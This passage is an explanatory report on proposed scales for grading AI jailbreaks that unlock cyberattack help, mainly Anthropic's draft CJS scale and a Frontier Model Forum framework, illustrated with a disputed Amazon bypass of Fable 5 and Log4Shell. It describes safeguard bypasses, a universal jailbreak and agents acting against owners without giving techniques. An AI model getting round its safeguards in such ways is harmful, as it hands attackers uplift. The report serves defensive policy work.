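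The saying about one way in fits the Hugging Face case much better than it fits Amazon's finding. Once the agents were out of their test environment, they could use each machine they took over to reach the next. Leaked access to a restricted model can be similarly serious. Tom's Hardware reported that in April 2026 outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the version of Mythos that Anthropic had withheld from the public. They didn't need to get past Fable 5's classifiers, because the model they reached didn't have those strong safeguards.

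## Grading a reported bypass

When Amazon's finding reached Washington in June 2026, Anthropic and the government had no common scale for rating how serious it was. Anthropic called the bypass minor, while officials treated it as an emergency. At the start of July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and the government has given some feedback.

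Somebody has to grade bypasses because the existence of one doesn't show how serious it is. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter article that compares grading jailbreaks with the standard scoring of software flaws, reports a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST. He proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Roughly, people can phrase the same request in endlessly many ways, but a developer can write only a limited number of rules. The proof doesn't show that the remaining bypasses are easy to find or that they unlock anything dangerous, so graders still have to measure both.

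### The four axes

Assessors using Anthropic's draft give a bypass a score on each of four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has | Existing tools or weaker models do as well | Expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences |
| **Breadth** | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | One vulnerability only, which scores 0 | Many different offensive tasks |
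| **Ease of weaponization** | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| **Discoverability** | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain, or uplift, is how much a technique adds to what a user can do as a hacker, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models it takes to reproduce the technique. A technique that gave an experienced hacker an exploit he could never have written, but that only a prompting specialist could reproduce, would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

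The quality of the output affects the gain too. If a technique produces 100 supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs the expertise the model was supposed to supply to pick out the three.

The discoverability score depends partly on what the finder does next. The same technique can score 0 while a researcher keeps it confidential and full marks after he posts it online. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it would be a poor basis for bounties, because paying by severity would give researchers less for keeping a bypass confidential than for publishing it.

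### From scores to a level

The four scores add up to a total, which corresponds to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low severity), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a total of zero is CJS-0 and the highest totals are CJS-4, and gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, an old method of attacking databases, is CJS-0 if the model only repeats what common tutorials contain.

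Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores fits this if each extra point multiplies the danger by some constant *k*. Write *G*, *B*, *W* and *D* for the scores on the four axes. Then

danger ∝ *k*^(*G* + *B* + *W* + *D*) = *k*^*G* × *k*^*B* × *k*^*W* × *k*^*D*

Anthropic doesn't publish this formula, but it shows why the scale needs a special rule for techniques that add no capability. Since *k*^0 is 1, not 0, such a technique would still score points for being broad, easy and public. Under the draft, a finding with zero capability gain is therefore rated CJS-0, and the other factors aren't scored.

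This means two assessors who differ by a single point on capability gain can end up far apart. If a technique would score 2 on each of the other three axes, a gain of 1 brings its total to 7, but with a gain of 0 those six points don't count.

The level that comes out of this calculation is a floor. Assessors may use their judgement to raise it but never to lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising it, though assessors may have others:

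- One output is serious enough to require a response by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no quick way to block the technique.
- The technique becomes much more dangerous in combination with another known weakness.

The ban on lowering a level applies to judgement within one assessment. A later assessment can still produce a lower level if the tools available to attackers have improved.

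### Log4Shell before and after

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a component that many programs use to record their activity. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Apache, which maintains Log4j, released a first fix on 10 December 2021, according to the security company Rapid7.

Anthropic imagines that somebody uses a bypass to get an AI model to find this flaw. Two versions of the example take place in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find it. The attacker gains a great deal, so the bypass is severe. Another version takes place today. The model does the same work, but the flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it. Against that baseline the capability gain is zero, so the bypass is CJS-0.

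The December 2021 case also shows why assessors need to be able to raise the calculated level. If the technique found only Log4Shell, it would score 0 for breadth, because it worked on a single vulnerability. But Log4Shell was a critical flaw in software used all over the world, and that kind of flaw is the first reason Anthropic gives for going above the calculated level.

Log4Shell can still do harm after a fall to CJS-0. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* cites a report from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that attackers still exploit it more often than most other flaws, because so many programs contain old copies of Log4j. Someone who gets help with it from a chatbot could still break into a company that never installed the patch. But he could get the same help elsewhere, so withdrawing the chatbot would do little to protect that company.

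### The June report scored twice

The table below applies the same reasoning to score Amazon's finding on the scale, first using Anthropic's account of the evidence and then using a hypothetical account. In the hypothetical account, the technique let Fable 5 find serious flaws that no other available model could find in large programs. No published evidence shows that this happened.

| Axis | On Anthropic's reading | Hypothetical: real capability gain |
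|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | 0, because weaker models found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit demonstration | 4, the maximum |
| **Breadth** | Not scored | Fairly low: various flaws, but one main kind of task |
| **Ease of weaponization** | Not scored | Middling: the researchers needed several manual steps |
| **Discoverability** | Not scored | High if the technique was easy to find; lower if secrecy counts for more |
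| **Result** | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, and assessors could raise it further |

The technique could be equally broad, easy to use and easy to find in both versions, and the result would still depend on whether it gave attackers something new. Officials worry that foreign adversaries could find the same way past the safeguards. That worry is about discoverability, and on Anthropic's reading the scoring stops before reaching it.

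Discoverability would have been hard to score because the draft's definitions support both a high score and a low one. The score could be high because Katie Moussouris, who read the report, found the technique easy, or low because Amazon told Anthropic and the government about it without publishing it. Assessors would need a rule for techniques that are secret but easy to guess.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a less favourable account of the June finding than Anthropic does. It describes researchers at Amazon and several other companies apparently extracting information useful for cyberattacks. The finding could still be CJS-0, because a free scanner also produces such information, and the grade depends on whether the model supplied more than the scanner would have.

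Showing that a weaker model can eventually produce the same result isn't enough to support a score of zero. Mitchell explains that a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or money an attacker needs. If Fable 5 found a flaw in one attempt and a cheaper model took 50 attempts and a hint, Fable 5 provided some gain. Anthropic hasn't published how many attempts each model took.

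Anthropic's comparison also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, while the scale grades a technique by what it unlocks, which may be more. The draft doesn't describe an experiment to measure this. Until someone runs one, a government and a developer could both apply the scale honestly and still disagree about whether the finding is CJS-0 or something much worse.

### Comparison with CVSS

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as the kind of agreed standard that does not exist for bypasses. CVSS rates a software vulnerability from 0 to 10, and vendors, security teams and regulators have used it as a common reference for nearly two decades.

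Log4Shell shows the main difference between CVSS and CJS. Rapid7 still lists it with a CVSS score of 10, the maximum, but a bypass that lets a model find it today is rated CJS-0. CVSS measures how severe the flaw is for a machine that has it, which doesn't change as more people learn about it. CJS measures how much a bypass adds to the other ways of finding the flaw. An engineer deciding whether to patch Log4j therefore needs the CVSS score, while a government deciding whether to withdraw a model that can find Log4Shell needs the CJS rating.

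People have often used CVSS for decisions it was not suited to. For years, US federal agencies used its scores to set deadlines for repairs. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws to repair by CVSS score alone worked no better than choosing at random. The scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the vulnerable machine is reachable from the internet. CISA has since replaced these deadlines with a decision procedure that considers such facts. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can let an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

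CJS is better than a bare CVSS score in this respect, because ease of weaponization and discoverability both help indicate how likely an attack is. But none of its axes measures whether attackers are already using the bypass, and Anthropic's emergency response depends partly on that. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a bypass that somebody is using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, and it promises to begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a case that severe.

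Resilient Cyber also points out that the same bypass can be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and a disaster in an agent that controls a company's live systems. CJS gives both the same level. This matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to leave its own agent running overnight, but less to a government deciding whether to withdraw a whole product, because the government has to consider every customer and some will have connected the product to important systems. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip the extra work of adjusting the score to their own circumstances, as they did with CVSS.

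### Who gives the score

The most obvious objection is that developers will be grading failures of their own products. A high score could bring bad publicity or another government order, so they have good reason to want a low one. Resilient Cyber compares this to the way some software vendors score their own vulnerabilities. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* complains more broadly that Anthropic wants the whole industry to follow rules it wrote. But Techzine agrees with Anthropic that, from what little is known, the June bypass was minor at most.

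The floor rule stops a developer from calculating a high total and then arguing for a lower one. But the developer also supplies the four scores that make up the total, so it can still avoid a high total by scoring the capability gain as zero.

Anthropic's other answer was to publish the draft, ask academics, companies and governments to criticise it, and involve competitors in writing it. This openness makes the definitions more trustworthy, but the draft doesn't give anyone independent the final decision on an individual score. Outsiders need the technique itself to check a score, and developers have good reason to keep it secret until they have repaired the safeguards. A sensible compromise would be to give the technique to an outside laboratory, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and let it score the capability gain.

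Outsiders can already make comparisons of this kind. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, ran the same attacks under the same conditions on four frontier models. The testers found hundreds of reliable bypasses in the two weakest models, covering cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon, and none in the two strongest. FAR.AI notes that developers usually compare a model's safeguards only with those of their own previous model, so customers and officials can't use those results to compare safeguards across developers.

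### When the baseline rises

A bypass can also earn a lower grade as overall danger rises, because open-weight models may come to offer similar capabilities without it. Anthropic has since tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that in ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 runs and Claude Mythos in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while two other leading open-weight models never succeeded.

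Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has been calling for regulation, so it benefits from showing that a free Chinese model is dangerous. If its figures are right, though, a bypass that released this much exploit-writing ability would have scored high in June and might score close to zero by the autumn, even though attackers would have become more capable.

Small steps can add up in the same way. Suppose attackers succeed 4% of the time with the best free tool. A bypass of a new model raises this to 6%, and the free tools then catch up before the next model arrives. If ten models in a row each add two percentage points like this, attackers will succeed 24% of the time, six times as often as at the start, although no assessor will have seen a bypass that added more than two points.

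The scale's defenders are right that withdrawing a commercial model achieves little if criminals already have a free one that is just as good. But this means the score doesn't measure the total danger, and officials who assumed it did would relax at the wrong time. They need a separate measure of what attackers can do with everything available to them. Capability tests on open-weight models can provide one.

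Assessors also have to decide which tools belong in the baseline. Suppose two companies sell equally strong models, and each model has an easy bypass. If assessors count each rival's bypassed model as an existing tool, both findings score zero and neither company has much reason to repair its safeguards. Assessors can avoid this by counting only what other products can do without a bypass. Anthropic's comparison in June seems to meet this stricter test, since the company said the other public models needed no bypass to find the flaws. The draft refers more loosely to "comparable publicly deployed resources".

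An open-weight model is a harder case, because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards permanently. Leaving it out of the baseline would be unrealistic. But Tom's Hardware points out that running a stripped-down GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes enormous computing power. Such a model may be part of the baseline for an intelligence agency but not for a teenager, so assessors should state which attacker they have in mind.

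### One grave output

A total can also hide a single dangerous result. A technique that took months to develop, that its finder has kept secret, and that works only on one catastrophic vulnerability nobody else knows about might score 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else. A public, easy and fairly broad technique that gives attackers only slight help might score 1 + 2 + 2 + 2, or 7.

Anthropic addresses this by letting the assessor raise the level when one output is severe enough, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. That covers this example, but it depends on the assessor choosing to raise the level, and the assessor may work for the company whose product failed.

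It also leaves out serious flaws that are easy to find but remain unknown because nobody has looked. If a bypass leads Fable 5 to such a flaw, and Claude Haiku 4.5 could have found it just as quickly, the capability gain looks like zero, even though the attacker now has a new zero-day. Anthropic's listed reason for raising a level mentions "difficult-to-discover" flaws, which doesn't cover this one. The list isn't exhaustive, so an assessor could still raise the level, but only if the rule that ends the scoring at zero leaves room for judgement afterwards. The draft would be clearer if it said that the rule does.

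### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari in *Explained*, so its version could become a standard across companies more easily than one published by Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* called the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it.

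The forum also scores a bypass on four axes, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. The forum then combines severity and likelihood into a rating from low to critical.

| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | No better than existing tools or models | Close to what the model can do with no safeguards |
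| **Capability scope** | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber work, without redesigning the technique |
| **Ease of deployment** | Needs constant steering by an expert | A novice can run it with little effort, and the attack is largely automated |
| **Ease of discovery** | Needs special access, infrastructure or a very large computing budget | Anyone can look it up |

The forum's change to the top score for capability gain is useful. Anthropic's draft compares the output with the work of human experts, whereas the forum compares it with the output of the same model without safeguards. For Fable 5, the forum's approach would mean comparing the bypassed product with Mythos 5 or an unguarded test version. This comparison was missing from the public argument in June.

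The forum also uses capability gain to set a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This should keep a slight gain from getting a high rating just because the technique is easy and public, and a very large gain from getting a low total. As in Anthropic's draft, the baseline changes with what attackers can already get. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic to knock it offline. Criminals already sell this as a service, so a bypass that helps with it scores zero unless the result is better than what an attacker could buy.

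A zero means that the developer should deal with the bypass through its ordinary policies and the usual cybersecurity ratings. The forum stresses that such a bypass can still be harmful. On Anthropic's reading, Amazon's finding would be graded zero. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### Adoption and rival schemes

Anthropic's draft scale has had at least one practical use. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit suspected cyber bypasses of Fable 5. In El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), the Spanish security blogger Chema Alonso treats the scale as the standard for judging these reports. He welcomes it because many research papers measure a bypass only by how many forbidden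 prompts it gets answered, which shows little about the damage the bypass could do.

The security vendor 0DIN has a rival score that works much more like those papers. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the formula is

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.30*R* + 0.30*F*)

*V* is the share of tested vendors whose products the technique affects, *M* is the share of models, *R* is the share of subjects it works on, and *F* is the quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a technique affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and produces output of 80% quality. It scores 6.95 out of 10.

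0DIN's formula has no term for what attackers can already do. A technique that got every model to give accurate tutorial-level answers on every forbidden subject could score 10 and still be CJS-0. A technique that worked on only one of the ten models, for one kind of task, but produced a perfect and devastating exploit would score 3.65. The score is useful for judging how much of the industry shares a weakness, but it would be a bad guide to whether a government should withdraw one model.

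OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 by the summer of 2026. It also covers problems such as corrupted training data and agents that act against their owners' wishes. Resilient Cyber calls this project the most natural place for a bypass scale because of its scope and the quality of its members. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the project, as are people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency.

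If each developer and regulator used a different grading scheme, the same bypass could be rated critical on one scale and trivial on another. This is a practical problem because serious bypasses affect more than Anthropic's products. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal bypass led OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and that Russian criminals have already used bypasses for hacking.

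As far as the public record shows, no government had adopted Anthropic's scale or the forum's by early December 2026, or tied a legal power to a level on either. The two frameworks provide common terms for describing a bypass, but an official who received a CJS-3 report would still have to decide whether to ask for a fix, restrict some users or order the model offline.
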